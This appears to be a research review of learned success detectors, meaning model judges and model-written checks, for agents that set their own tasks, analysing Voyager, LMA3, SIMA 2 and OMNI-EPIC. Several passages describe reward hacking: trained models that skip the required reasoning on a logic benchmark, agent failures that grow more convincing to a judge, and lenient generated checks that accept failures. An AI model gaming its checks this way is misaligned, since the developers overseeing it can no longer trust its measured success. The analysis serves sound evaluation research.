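# Learned success detectors for tasks that AI systems set themselves

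## What a success detector is and why its errors matter

A success detector is a procedure that decides whether an attempt at a task succeeded. For most of the history of AI, programmers wrote one by hand for each task, such as a test for checkmate in chess or a scoring rule in a video game. Some newer systems invent their own training tasks, which have no hand-written tests. Instead, a trained model or code written by a model judges each attempt. The agent (the model being trained) learns from these judgments, so it learns the wrong thing when they are wrong.

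Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, treated a success detector as a reward function with only two values. They trained a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text, to answer yes-or-no questions such as whether an agent had placed a cactus to the left of a sofa. Such answers can be used to train an agent or to grade a finished one.

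### The loop

A proposer, usually a language model or VLM, states a task in words. The agent attempts the task, producing a trajectory, which is the record of what it observed, did and said. The detector uses the trajectory or the final state of the environment to judge whether the attempt succeeded. A training algorithm uses that judgment to update the agent, and the proposer states another task.

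Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024) formalize this arrangement in *Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE)*, a system for training web-browsing agents. The true distribution of tasks that users will ask for is hidden during training, and so is the true reward, such as whether the user got what they wanted. One model therefore proposes tasks in place of the users, and another judges the attempts in place of the true reward. The designers hope that progress on these substitutes carries over to real users' tasks. They have reason to, because a model can be a usable judge of tasks that it performs badly. For example, it is easier to confirm from a screenshot that a product is in a shopping cart than to find the product and put it there.

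The training step is reinforcement learning. The agent acts and receives a number as a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the agent to make the behavior that earned higher numbers more likely. In these systems the number is often just 1 for an accepted attempt and 0 for a rejected one. PAE uses about the simplest algorithm available, which trains the agent to imitate only the accepted attempts. Other systems sample several attempts at one task and push the agent toward those that scored above the group's average. Both methods treat a mistaken 1 the same as a correct one.

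A detector's verdicts can also affect which tasks come next. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for simulated robots that archives each task as learned or failed. The proposer draws on this archive when it writes new tasks, so if a failed task is marked as learned, a skill the agent lacks becomes a basis for harder tasks.

### Why nobody can write the test in advance

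To write a success test by hand, a programmer has to know the task. Suppose a user wants an agent to find a listing for a certain phone on a classifieds site and leave an offer as a comment. The programmer has to decide which listings count and write code that looks for the comment. Benchmark designers do this for a few hundred fixed tasks, and their rules still make errors. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared the official rules of several web benchmarks with expert labels. Of the attempts that passed the rules, 83.8% were real successes, but only 55.9% of all real successes passed, partly because an agent may find a valid solution that the rule's author never considered. When a proposer produces new tasks throughout training, programmers don't have time to write even these imperfect rules.

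Developers may also lack access to the data they need to check success. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes Google DeepMind's agent for 3D games. For tasks fixed beforehand, its developers could measure success in research environments by reading the true positions of objects. Commercial games mostly do not expose such data, so the developers wrote checks that look for text on the screen, and where no such check was practical they paid for five human ratings per video. None of these methods was suitable once the system began to set its own tasks, so the developers used Gemini, Google's general model, to score the videos. Some tasks also have no clear end state to test for. Du and colleagues give the example of generating an entertaining story.

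What such systems need is a detector that works for whatever task turns up, which Faldor and colleagues call a "universal reward function".

### Model judges and generated checks

One of the two families of detector is the model judge, a language model or VLM that reads a record of the attempt. In PAE, the judge receives the last three screenshots and the agent's final answer; other judges receive many frames, a list of actions or a text description of the screen. Because a model judge works from pixels and text, it can be used on any website or game, but it has no access to anything missing from the record. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) examined 48 attempts at phone tasks that nearly all of its judge designs got wrong when they used GPT-5-mini. In 12 of these, the judges relied on the final screenshot and missed a success earlier in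 the attempt. In 7, the relevant change never appeared on the screen.

A generated check is a success detector that a model writes as code. For the task "run forward", an OMNI-EPIC check might read the robot's position directly from the simulator and test whether it has passed a threshold. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes a more recent pipeline for desktop agents, in which a model writes a file, reward.py, that examines the lasting result of the task and returns a score between 0 and 1. Such code gives the same answer every time and can use internal state that no screenshot contains. But it tests only the conditions that the model wrote into it. It also needs an environment that exposes its internal state, which is why PAE does not use it for live websites.

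The families also tend to err in different directions. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of faulty checkers in language-model training and concluded that judges mostly err by accepting bad work, while model-written tests mostly err by rejecting good work. I would not rely heavily on this as a rule.

The only evidence for the second half of the claim is a single audit of code-repair tests, and the first half can reverse when the judges use a different underlying model. On the phone tasks, the errors shared by judges built on GPT-5-mini were mostly rejections of real successes (30 of 48), while the errors shared by judges built on Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open vision-language model, were mostly acceptances of failures (71 of 78).

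### Four outcomes and three measures

Researchers evaluate a detector by comparing its verdicts with ground truth, which comes from a trusted source such as careful human labeling. The detector can accept a real success (a true positive) or reject it (a false negative), and it can reject a failed attempt (a true negative) or accept it (a false positive). Human labels can also be inconsistent. In the phone study, pairs of annotators gave the same label 88.4% of the time before they discussed their disagreements.

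Precision is the share of accepted attempts that really succeeded. Recall is the share of real successes that the detector accepts. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detector's accuracy on real successes and its accuracy on real failures, so a detector that always gives the more common answer scores 0.5, the same as random guessing.

Precision matters most when accepted attempts become training data, and it depends on more than the detector. Let b be the true success rate of the agent, T the share of successes that the detector accepts (its recall) and F the share of failures that it accepts. Accepted successes make up bT of all attempts, and accepted failures make up (1 − b)F. Hence:

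precision = bT / (bT + (1 − b)F)

Take a detector with T = 0.9 and F = 0.1, and give it 1,000 attempts.

| True success rate b | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | about 8% |

Every row uses the same detector, with a balanced accuracy of 0.9, and only the agent's success rate changes. To get back to 90% precision at b = 1% with the same T, the designers would have to cut F from 10% to about 0.1%.

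These values of T and F are realistic. The judges that Wang and colleagues tested were right 76% to 91% of the time across 931 human-labeled attempts. On tasks from the AndroidWorld benchmark, their GPT-5-mini judge had a precision of 86.9% and a recall of 93.6%. Together with its accuracy, these figures imply an F of about 9%.

Judges with the same accuracy can differ widely in F. Two other judges in that comparison, built on GPT-5.2 and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, were both 88.8% accurate, but their precision and recall imply an F of about 3% for the GPT-5.2 judge and 14% for the Qwen judge. On tasks where the agent succeeds 5% of the time, the formula would give them precisions of roughly 56% and 26%. Wang and colleagues also trained agents on each judge's verdicts. The best success rate on the easier tasks was 42.6% with the stricter GPT-5.2 judge and 39.9% with the Qwen judge. The two agents tied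 on the full task set at the end of training, and the researchers call the difference only suggestive.

### Why new, hard tasks are the worst case

Agents normally have a low success rate when they meet something new. Before any training on game actions, two Gemini models completed 3.2% and 7.0% of the tasks in SIMA 2's training environments. A detector with T = 0.9 and F = 0.1 would have had a precision of about 23% on the first model's attempts and 40% on the second's.

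Systems that propose their own tasks seek out tasks of this kind. OMNI-EPIC is designed to generate tasks that differ from everything in its archive. In *R-Zero* (2025), one language model writes mathematics questions for another and is rewarded when the solver's repeated answers disagree. But designers also try to keep tasks within the agent's reach. R-Zero's reward peaks when half of the solver's answers agree, and SIMA 2's developers prompt Gemini for tasks that the agent can probably achieve. If this worked, b would stay fairly high and the problem would be mild.

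The system observes only the acceptance rate, bT + (1 − b)F, not b itself. With F = 0.1, that rate is 10% even for a task the agent never completes. It is therefore hard to tell from the verdicts alone whether a task is hopeless or just difficult, with the agent starting to make progress.

T and F also vary with the difficulty of the task and the strength of the model being judged. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge one another's answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The judges accepted fewer of the correct answers on harder problems, and the mistakes of stronger models were harder to catch. Gupta and Joshi report that judges rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest, and that in one case the share of wrong answers caught fell from 68% to 17% as the answering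 model got stronger. The judges assessed written answers rather than trajectories, so the exact figures may not carry over to agents. But if T drops to 0.5 on hard tasks while F stays at 0.1, precision at b = 1% falls from 8% to just under 5%.

The harm from these errors depends on the training method. An agent that imitates accepted attempts at 8% precision copies failures eleven times out of twelve. Methods that compare attempts at the same task are more robust. If the errors are random, a success receives an average reward of 0.9 and a failure 0.1, so the average update still points in the right direction but is scaled by T − F, here 0.8. However, these methods need some successes to compare. At b = 1%, a group of eight attempts contains no successes about 92% of the time, and any difference in reward within such a group is noise.

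### Honest mistakes, reward hacking and broken tasks

A failed attempt can earn a reward simply because the detector made a mistake. In the phone study, the Qwen judges often accepted half-finished work or overlooked a condition, such as the word "nearest" in a request about parking. The agent had done nothing to cause these errors.

Reward hacking is earning reward through an error in how success is measured, without doing the task. An ordinary detector error can become reward hacking when training makes the behavior that triggers it more common. According to Gupta and Joshi, this happens only if the error depends on some property of the attempt, such as a phrase or a format, and the agent produces that property often enough for training to reinforce it. An agent cannot learn to trigger a random error. Hacking also doesn't require any intent to cheat. In one of their cases, a logic benchmark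 asked models to work out a general rule, but its checker tested only the resulting labels. Trained models listed the labels and skipped the rule, one of them on up to 74% of the hard tasks. A low F measured before training guarantees little, because long training against one detector can raise it.

Sometimes the task itself is flawed. The *ProCUA-SFT Technical Report* (2026), on training data for desktop agents, gives the example of a proposer that sets a task involving "the Q3 report on the Desktop" when no such file exists. For an impossible task, b is zero, so every acceptance is a false positive, and a model trained on the accepted attempts learns to make up files. If a task is ambiguous, two careful people could disagree about the verdict. A more accurate judge would not fix either problem. *Occamy-1.0* (Accio Team, 2026), a report on a model for office work, points out that infeasible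 and difficult tasks can look identical when both score low. The team therefore admits a task to training only after a run has shown a valid way to complete it.

Invalid tasks can displace valid ones. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) sampled 200 questions from each of five rounds of R-Zero and had a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, judge whether each was well posed. The valid share fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. R-Zero then keeps only the questions on which the solver's answers agree moderately, which it treats as a sign of useful difficulty. After that filter, only 27.6% of the fifth-round questions were valid, presumably because a question with no right answer also produces scattered answers. These percentages depend on GPT-5.6-Sol's judgment, but a training experiment supports them. The researchers took 1,273 questions, 507 of them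 invalid, and trained one solver on the originals and another on a set in which GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired the invalid ones. Across seven mathematics benchmarks, the solver trained on the originals averaged 46.54 and the one trained on the repaired set averaged 49.91.

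## Video games and text worlds: Voyager, LMA3 and SIMA 2

Voyager and LMA3, both from 2023, are agents that set their own goals in a game and use a language model to judge whether they have achieved them. In both, the language model bases its judgment on text from the game, such as an inventory list, whereas the judge in SIMA 2, two years later, used only video.

### Voyager: judging Minecraft from the inventory

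*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent for Minecraft, a game of gathering, crafting and building with no fixed objective. The agent uses GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest language model, with separate prompts for different steps. GPT-4 first proposes a task based on the agent's situation and the tasks it has completed or failed. It then writes a JavaScript program to carry out the task. After the program runs in the game, GPT-4 judges the outcome, a step called self-verification.

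If the judge accepts, Voyager stores the program in a skill library for later programs to reuse. If it rejects, GPT-4 revises the program, and after four rounds without success Voyager moves on to another task. No model's weights change. A false positive puts a faulty program in the library, where other programs may build on it. It also adds the task to the list of completed tasks, so the proposer plans later tasks as if the agent had a skill it lacks.

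Voyager's judge receives the task, some general advice about it, and a written description of the agent's state after the attempt: biome, time, nearby blocks, health, hunger, position, equipment, inventory and the contents of chests. It receives no images, because the available version of GPT-4 accepted only text. It returns a line of reasoning, a verdict of true or false and, after a failure, a critique that goes into the next programming prompt.

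The prompt includes worked examples that show the judge how to infer what happened from the final state. In these examples, two oak logs and two spruce logs satisfy "Mine 3 wood logs", since exceeding the requirement counts as success. Rotten flesh in the inventory means that the agent killed a zombie, and a full hunger bar means that it ate. These inferences can be wrong because the judge gets no description of the state before the attempt, and the agent keeps its inventory even when it dies. The judge would therefore pass a new zombie task if the agent still had rotten flesh from an earlier fight, and an eating task if the agent began with a full hunger bar and ate nothing.

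Wang and colleagues don't report such cases. The error they mention is a false negative, in which the judge did not count spider string as evidence that the agent had beaten a spider. They give no error rates. They also note that the proposer sometimes generated tasks that called for items that don't exist in the game, such as a copper sword. A judge that checks the inventory for the item should reject every attempt, so the main harm is probably a few wasted rounds.

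To find out how much self-verification contributed, the developers removed it. GPT-4 then wrote a program for each task and revised it three times, with no verdict on whether the task was done. The agent discovered 73% fewer distinct items, a bigger loss than from removing either of the other kinds of feedback (the game's messages and the program's error reports). This is good evidence that a judge helps but little evidence of how accurate the judge was, because the change also removed the critiques and wasted effort on finished tasks. At four rounds per task, the 160 rounds of the main experiments would cover only 40 tasks.

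The judge was also not enough by itself. The developers gave the same self-verification module to Reflexion, an earlier agent design, and told it only to explore and collect as many items as possible. It found five kinds of item in each of its three runs, while Voyager found 63. Replacing Voyager's proposed tasks with randomly ordered ones cut the number of items it discovered by 93%.

All these figures count items the agent obtained in the game. GPT-4's verdicts affected what Voyager did next but were not part of the score, so mistaken verdicts of success could not have inflated the results.

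### LMA3: naming the goal after the attempt

Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues used a smaller world in *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (2023). Their agent, LMA3, is "autotelic", meaning that it sets its own goals, and it plays a text game that takes place in a kitchen. It has 25 moves per episode, each a command such as "slice orange bell pepper", and the game returns a sentence describing the result of each one. LMA3 uses ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) in three roles.

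LMA3's goal generator reads the agent's previous attempt and up to 60 goals the agent has already mastered, then combines two to four of those goals into a new one. For example, "serve a meal" might consist of dicing and frying an apple, slicing a potato and cooking the potato in the oven. The generator starts only after 4,000 episodes, during which the agent practices simpler goals.

Those simpler goals come from ChatGPT, which also acts as the relabeler. After each episode, it reads the record and lists up to ten things the agent achieved, whether or not the agent was trying to do them, and the step at which each happened. If an agent tries to cook a meal but only opens the fridge, the episode still provides a successful example of opening the fridge. This helps with low success rates on new tasks, because an attempt is much more likely to be a real success when the model picks the goal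 afterward to fit it.

The relabeler can also list things that never happened, so ChatGPT has a third role as the reward function. It reads the same record and answers yes or no to whether the agent achieved the proposed goal, each of its parts and each goal the relabeler described. The prompt includes examples of goals to reject, such as cooking an omelet in a game that has no omelets.

Colas and colleagues compared the reward function with human labels on 100 attempts, 56 successful and 44 failed. It marked 91% of the successes and 9% of the failures as successful. That gives a precision of about 93% in this sample, but if only one attempt in ten had succeeded, the same rates would give about 53%. The 9% figure also comes from only four mistakes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 21%.

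The way LMA3 learns could make those mistakes last. For each goal, it stores the shortest sequence of actions it has found that achieved the goal. A sequence that skips a necessary step is usually shorter than one that includes it, so a single sequence accepted by mistake can replace a correct one. Errors in timing matter too, because the stored sequence ends at the step where the model marks the goal as met. One of the examples in the relabeler's prompt credits the agent with cutting a potato at step 84, when it had only picked the potato up and did not cut it until step 85. The paper does not measure how often either problem occurred.

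LMA3's developers wrote 69 goals, such as slicing a yellow potato, with hard-coded tests that the agent never saw during training. At the end, they used these tests to search the agent's stored sequences and found solutions to 98% of the goals. The agent's success rate before the search was lower because the relabeler had not always named what the agent had done. The 98% result is solid evidence that the agent had stored solutions to simple goals, but it doesn't show that the agent always knew which goal each solution achieved.

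But LMA3 also produced around 9,000 distinct goal descriptions of its own, including "waste food" and tidying up the kitchen. These had no hard-coded tests, so the developers measured the agent's mastery of them with the same ChatGPT reward function that had determined what the agent stored.

### SIMA 2: a score from 0 to 100

Google DeepMind announced *SIMA 2* in November 2025 and published its technical paper that December. The agent is a small Gemini model that takes the game's screen as input and controls a keyboard and mouse. Its developers first trained it on recordings of human play, then by reinforcement learning on tasks with verification functions. They then tested whether it could improve using tasks and rewards supplied by Gemini, in environments held out from the earlier training.

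In the full version of this process, one Gemini model sets the tasks. It runs alongside the game, gives the agent an instruction suited to the current situation, and can change the instruction as play goes on. The developers steer the model through its prompt and can also give it evaluation results, so that it sets more practice on the agent's weak skills.

A separate Gemini model watches the video of each attempt and gives it a score from 0 to 100. Its prompt contains a rubric that covers several aspects of performance, including whether the agent completed the task and how well it avoided unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as a success. The developers then train the agent on the scored attempts and repeat the cycle.

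The *SIMA 2* paper describes arriving at the rubric by adjusting the prompt until the scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of paired attempts. In each pair, a person had chosen the attempt that carried out the instruction better. The paper does not report how often the final scores agreed with people, or the judge's precision or recall.

Preference pairs are a weak basis for a pass mark because they show which of two attempts is better, but not whether either one succeeded. A judge could rank every pair correctly and still give a score of 55 to attempts that failed. The developers also collected yes-or-no human ratings of success, which could have been used to test the pass mark, but they mention only the pairs when describing the rubric.

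The score is also hard to interpret because it combines whether the agent completes a task with how directly it does so. An agent that completes the same tasks with less wandering should score higher, so a gain of 25 points may not mean the agent succeeds 25 percentage points more often.

#### Results in ASKA and in generated worlds

ASKA is a Viking survival game in which the player gathers resources and builds a village. The developers first ran the process on a fixed list of tasks, such as gathering berries, opening a workshop's menu and putting out a campfire. This let them measure improvement at known tasks separately from the effects of the task setter. At the start, the agent scored above 50 on fewer than a quarter of the tasks. After several rounds of training, it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played the game for at least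 several hours.

In a second experiment, the developers used the whole process and told the task setter to focus on skills needed to progress in the game. ASKA's crafting menu differs from those in the training games, and the agent struggled with it at first. The task setter gave it extra practice, and it learned to use the menu. The developers then gave the trained agent instructions by hand to see how far it could get through ASKA's sequence of technologies. It built a shelter within an hour, getting much further than the original SIMA 2 had.

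The last experiment took place in worlds generated by Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that produces an interactive scene from a text description or an image. The agent trained on tasks in urban scenes, mostly navigating to a target, such as a lollipop in a candy store. The developers then tested it in natural landscapes, with tasks such as reaching a red mushroom. Scores rose on nearly all the urban tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the natural ones.

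### When the judge that gave the reward also measures progress

The Gemini reward model that supplied the training scores also produced the reported scores on ASKA's fixed tasks, and the Genie 3 scores came from the same process. These results show that the agent learned to produce videos that the reward model scores more highly, but they don't establish how much of the gain was real improvement at the tasks.

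Suppose a detector accepts 90% of successes, and an agent starts with a true success rate of 20%. Two very different kinds of training could produce the same rise in accepted attempts:

| | True success rate | Share of failures accepted | Share of all attempts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 10% | 26% |
| The agent gets better at the tasks | 70% | 10% | 66% |
| The agent's failures become more convincing | 20% | 60% | 66% |

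The last row is reward hacking, which can happen even if the judge doesn't change. A real training run could contain some of both, and the acceptance rate alone does not distinguish them.

Comparing the agent with people on the same scale does not solve this problem, because the agent had trained for several rounds on this judge's scores and the human players had not. An agent could overtake the players by getting better at the game or by fitting the rubric more closely, for instance by cutting out movements that people make while looking around.

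The natural landscapes were new to the agent, so the test rules out the possibility that it merely memorized routes through the urban scenes. The test is still weaker evidence of skill than it seems, because the same judge scored both settings. If the judge tended to give credit for walking up to a prominent object and stopping, an agent could learn that habit in the urban scenes and get credit for it in the natural ones.

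The shelter in ASKA is better evidence because whether the agent built it doesn't depend on the judge's opinion. The paper also shows the improved agent putting out a campfire and finding a rain collector, an object it had to learn to recognize. These results are good reason to think the improvement was real. But the technology test was a demonstration in which people chose the instructions, and it doesn't measure how accurate the scores on the other tasks were.

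### The checks used elsewhere in the paper

For most of the paper's other results, the developers used more independent measures: the game's true state, hand-written checks of the screen and human ratings. SIMA 2 roughly doubled SIMA 1's success rate on both the human and the automatic evaluations. Because such different methods agree, a quirk in one of them is unlikely to explain the result.

The hand-written tests also had weaknesses, and the developers tightened them for SIMA 2. Tests that depend on text used to pass as soon as the text was detected, so an agent pressing keys at random might succeed by briefly opening the right menu. Now the text has to stay on the screen for several seconds, on tasks where this makes sense, which favors agents that stop when they have done what they were asked. Some tasks also limit how many actions the agent may take after finishing. SIMA 1's measured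 success rate fell under the stricter evaluations, although part of the drop came from harder tasks that were added.

This sort of repair is possible because a person can read the rule and see what it misses. A model judge's rubric can also include directness as a criterion, but nobody can tell from the rubric how the model will apply it to a particular video.

ASKA was one of the games with hand-written tests. The developers used these tests to compare SIMA 1 with SIMA 2 before self-improvement, but the paper doesn't report the self-improved agent's scores on them. That comparison would have been the most useful. Even if the tests covered only some of the practiced skills, they would have shown whether higher scores from the judge came with higher scores on a measure that played no part in training.

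Genie 3 offers no such option. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents*, a survey by Dong, Xia and colleagues (2026), distinguishes physics simulators, whose state is explicit, from learned world models, whose state is implicit. A simulator stores the position of the mushroom, and a program can compare it with the agent's. A learned model generates the next images without keeping a readable record of such positions. Success must be judged from the images, so a more independent test would need human raters or at least a different model.

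### One model family in every role

In SIMA 2's full self-improvement process, Gemini models set the tasks, perform them and score them. Voyager and LMA3 also used a single model family throughout, but their judges could check their answers against text from the game. Even if GPT-4 had a mistaken idea of what a wooden pickaxe was, the inventory would still show whether the agent had one, whereas SIMA 2's judge has to recognize the object in the video.

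Because the task setter, agent and judge are related models, they may make the same mistake. If Gemini confused ASKA's rain collector with another wooden structure, the task setter could ask for the rain collector, the agent could walk to the wrong structure, and the judge could still give the attempt a high score. Nothing in the process would reveal the error, and each round of training would strengthen it. Repeating the attempt would not help either, because the errors would not be random and would not cancel out.

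The choice of ASKA may add to the risk. The developers picked it partly because it is recent (an unfinished version has been on sale since June 2024) and therefore unfamiliar to the agent and to Gemini. It is also unfamiliar to the judge, which has to recognize a rain collector from the start, whereas an agent can learn what one looks like through practice.

The judge may do better than the agent would in its place, because it can watch the whole attempt after it has finished and doesn't have to move a mouse accurately or react in time. Most of the listed ASKA tasks also have visible results, such as a fire going out, so shared errors are probably less common on them than on tasks that depend on fine details. Comparing a sample of the verdicts with human labels, as LMA3's developers did, would begin to show how common these errors are.

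The judge's mistakes would also affect which skills the agent practices. In the ASKA run, the task setter used the judge's evaluations to find weak skills. If the judge scored crafting too high, crafting would look like a strength and the agent would practice it less.

### Game agents in 2026

In November 2026, Google DeepMind still listed SIMA 2 as its current agent of this kind. The worlds agents can practice in have improved, however. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) presents a successor to Genie 3 with sound, more advanced physics and more natural human motion. Better worlds give an agent more to learn from, but they do not test whether it has succeeded.

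Dong and colleagues count verifiers and task generators, along with the training method, as parts of the improvement process. They call self-improvement recursive in the strict sense only if the agent's progress also improves that process, and they find that few systems do this. SIMA 2's paper describes no step that improves the judge. The same judge therefore scores each new version of the agent, even though a stronger agent's mistakes may be harder to spot.

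The benchmark *GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, September 2026) provides the kind of independent test that SIMA 2's self-improvement results lack. It adapted the PAE design to old Game Boy games. Gemma-4-31B, an open vision-language model from Google, looked at the screen, suggested tasks, attempted them and judged its own success. It then practiced the accepted tasks from slightly altered starting positions. The researchers trained an agent to imitate the attempts that the model had judged successful, and tested it on hand-made tasks whose completion functions compare the screen with known frames.

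Every attempt in the training set had passed the model's check, but training the agent to imitate those attempts reduced its success on tasks that the model did not judge.

Bad verdicts may not have been to blame, since the imitation training may have damaged other abilities and the test included games the agent had never practiced. But Ashok and colleagues also found that current models often fail at these games because they misread the screen, and a model that misreads the screen while playing will probably do so while judging. SIMA 2 started with much more game experience, so its results could genuinely be better. The benchmark shows that an outside test is worth running, because a self-judged process can fill its training set with apparent successes and still produce a worse agent.

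Some newer game agents learn without a success detector. Ashok and colleagues tried rewarding an agent for reaching screens unlike those it had already seen, then had a model write guides to each game from the most surprising moments. The guides raised task completion by 22% on some games but lowered it by 30% in the worst case. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026) describes an agent that follows plans in the form of generated video and learns from its own play which actions carry them out. It received no rewards or labeled actions, and on early-game items it matched a version trained with labeled actions. This approach relies on the video planner to correctly depict a successful attempt before the agent makes one.

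Other systems keep the reward but choose tasks that a program can check. *Player-1* (2026), which trains a game agent on synthetic experience, lists several systems that build interactive tasks together with verifiable rewards. It also lists SIMA 2, which uses Gemini as the judge.

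## OMNI-EPIC: success checks written by the model that writes the task

OMNI-EPIC, Faldor and colleagues' 2024 system for simulated robots, relies on generated success checks. Its models are now several generations old, but the paper includes enough code for readers to compare a task's requirements with what its check tests.

### From a sentence to a simulator

In the main experiments, the agent controls a robot modeled on R2D2 from *Star Wars* in PyBullet, a physics simulator that tracks the exact position of every object. The robot can do nothing, move forward or backward, turn left or right, or jump.

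In each round, Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest language model, reads up to five archived tasks that the agent learned and up to five that it failed. It describes a new task in words, usually including what counts as success. In a separate call, the same model turns the description into a Python program. Some of the program's functions build the world and move objects such as swinging platforms. The reward function returns the numbers that the agent learns from, another function decides when an attempt ends, and `get_success` returns true or false to indicate whether the agent succeeded.

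GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, then compares the new task with the ten most similar ones in the archive and discards it if it adds nothing interesting. If GPT-4o keeps the task, a reinforcement learning algorithm trains an agent on it for two million steps, which takes about an hour on two graphics processors. If `get_success` returns true for the trained agent, the task enters the archive as learned. Otherwise, a model revises the program and the agent trains again. If the agent fails again, the task enters the archive as failed.

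The reward function and the success check serve different purposes. In a task where a robot must cross a bridge with moving segments, the reward function rewards the robot for staying on the bridge and for the distance it covers, because an agent rewarded only on arrival might never learn to cross. The success check only tests whether the robot arrived.

### Why the developers rejected vision-language models

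Faldor and colleagues first tried a VLM as the judge. It received the task description, the environment code and an image made of snapshots taken once a second. It then had to describe the scene, reason about it and answer yes or no. In preliminary tests they found the available models too inaccurate, so they used generated checks instead. They give no error rates for these tests.

The setup may have caused some of the trouble. The prompt contained two instructions for doubtful cases, one to make an educated guess and one to say that the robot had failed. Snapshots a second apart can also miss a brief event, such as a ball grazing the robot.

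The developers saw that code can't easily tell whether a pile of boxes looks like an elephant, though it can easily read a robot's position. They expected VLMs to improve quickly and become usable as judges, and later robot studies tested this expectation.

Another advantage of the VLM judge was its instruction to count a task as failed if the environment made success impossible. A `get_success` function has no such step. If the model makes a mistake about the task when it writes the environment, it will probably repeat the mistake in the check.

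### Construction Site Cleanup

One of the printed tasks, "Construction Site Cleanup", shows how much a success check can differ from the task description. Five bricks, five metal scraps and five wooden planks lie on a building site. The robot has to pick up each piece of debris, carry it to the bin for its material and return to its starting point, while avoiding a bulldozer and an excavator. It may carry only one piece at a time.

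The program tests something easier:

| What the description asks for | What the code tests |
|---|---|
| Pick up each piece | The robot has touched the piece |
| Carry one piece at a time | Nothing |
| Place each piece in the correct bin | After the robot's touch, the piece has touched the correct bin |
| Avoid the vehicles | Nothing in `get_success`; the reward function deducts a point for contact |
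| Return to the start | The robot is within one meter of its starting point |

The bins are also solid, because the program creates them with the same function it uses for the bricks, which produces a filled block with no opening. Debris can lean against a bin or lie on top of it, but can't go inside. A robot with R2D2's six actions couldn't lift the debris anyway. The task as described is therefore impossible, and any attempt the check accepted would be a false positive.

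`get_success` checks a list of flags, one for each piece of debris, rather than where the debris is. During an attempt, the flags can only change from false to true. The robot could therefore push a brick against the outside of the brick bin, knock it away while fetching the next one, and still get credit for both. It could also push several pieces at once. The excavator, which in the code is a ball one meter across that travels in a circle, might also help. By the printed coordinates, the ball passes through the middle of the metal bin, so it could sweep a scrap against the bin after the robot had only touched the scrap.

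The success check ignores collisions partly because of how the task description is written. The description requires the robot to avoid the vehicles, but the list of success conditions a few lines later mentions only the debris and the return to the start. The model that wrote the check followed that list and left out the earlier requirement.

Even the weaker version would be hard, because the robot would have to bring 15 pieces to the right bins. An agent that managed this would have learned something about sorting, but the archive would record that it had learned to pick up and carry debris.

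This task comes from a 200-iteration run in which the developers trained no agents and assumed that every task would succeed, so that they could show a larger variety of tasks. The code shows that the check has a gap, but no agent attempted the task, so nobody observed one exploiting it.

### Checks from the run with trained agents

The developers also carried out shorter runs in which agents did train, and the printed code from one of them contains similar gaps:

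| Task | What the description requires | What `get_success` accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Push a cube into a target zone | The cube is in the zone | The robot is in the zone |
| Climb a box and jump onto a wall | The robot gets on top of the wall | The robot touches any part of the wall |
| Dodge flying balls | The robot survives for 60 seconds | The robot survives for 16 seconds |
| Cross a bridge with gaps and moving segments | The robot reaches the end platform | The robot is within 25 centimeters of the platform's center |

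The cube check tests whether a number named `cube_distance_to_target_zone` is small enough, but the function that supplies the number always measures from the robot. The name makes this error easy to miss. In an almost identical task just before this one, the program measured from the cube, so the model was capable of getting it right.

The bridge check has the opposite fault. The platform is three meters long and half a meter thick, and the program uses half the thickness where it should use half the length. An agent standing on the platform a meter from its center would fail the check. The trained agent passed anyway, probably because its reward kept increasing as it moved closer to the center.

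Three of these four checks accept failures, unlike the code-repair tests in Gupta and Joshi's survey, which mostly erred by rejecting good work. These examples were selected for their visible faults, so they don't give an error rate for robot tasks, but they show that a generated check can easily be too lenient.

A person can find these mistakes by reading the code, as with SIMA 2's hand-written tests. Most of the checks are only a few lines long.

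### What 72.7% agreement means

To test the detector, Faldor and colleagues recruited 50 people online to watch videos of the robot, read the task descriptions and judge whether it had succeeded. The participants' judgments agreed with the detector's 72.7% of the time. Because they compared the videos with the descriptions rather than the code, the study could in principle catch errors like those above.

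Agreement differs from precision because it falls both when the detector accepts an attempt that people rejected and when it rejects an attempt that people accepted. Only the first kind of disagreement lowers precision. The paper does not report the two kinds separately or give the number of videos.

In the main run with training, agents passed 16 tasks and failed 6. If people had given one verdict on each of these 22 tasks, an agreement of 72.7% would mean 16 matches and 6 disagreements. Precision could then be anywhere from 62.5%, if all 6 disagreements were about accepted attempts and only 10 of those 16 were real successes, to 100%, if all 6 were about rejected attempts.

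A person who answered "yes" to every video would also have agreed with the detector on 16 of the 22 tasks, or 72.7% again. The match with the published figure may be a coincidence, since the study could have used other videos. But given the match, the figure alone cannot show that the detector distinguishes success from failure.

Some of the disagreement may come from participants' mistakes, since each response took less than a minute and a viewer could easily miss a light touch or misjudge a distance. Even so, participants disputed roughly one verdict in four, and the system treats each verdict as final.

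### Can an agent hack a check that gives no reward?

Faldor and colleagues argue that `get_success` is less open to reward hacking than the reward function because it does not affect how the agent learns. This is a good argument within a single task. The agent gets no reward for passing the check, so if the reward function is sound and only the check is faulty, training does not specifically push the agent toward the fault.

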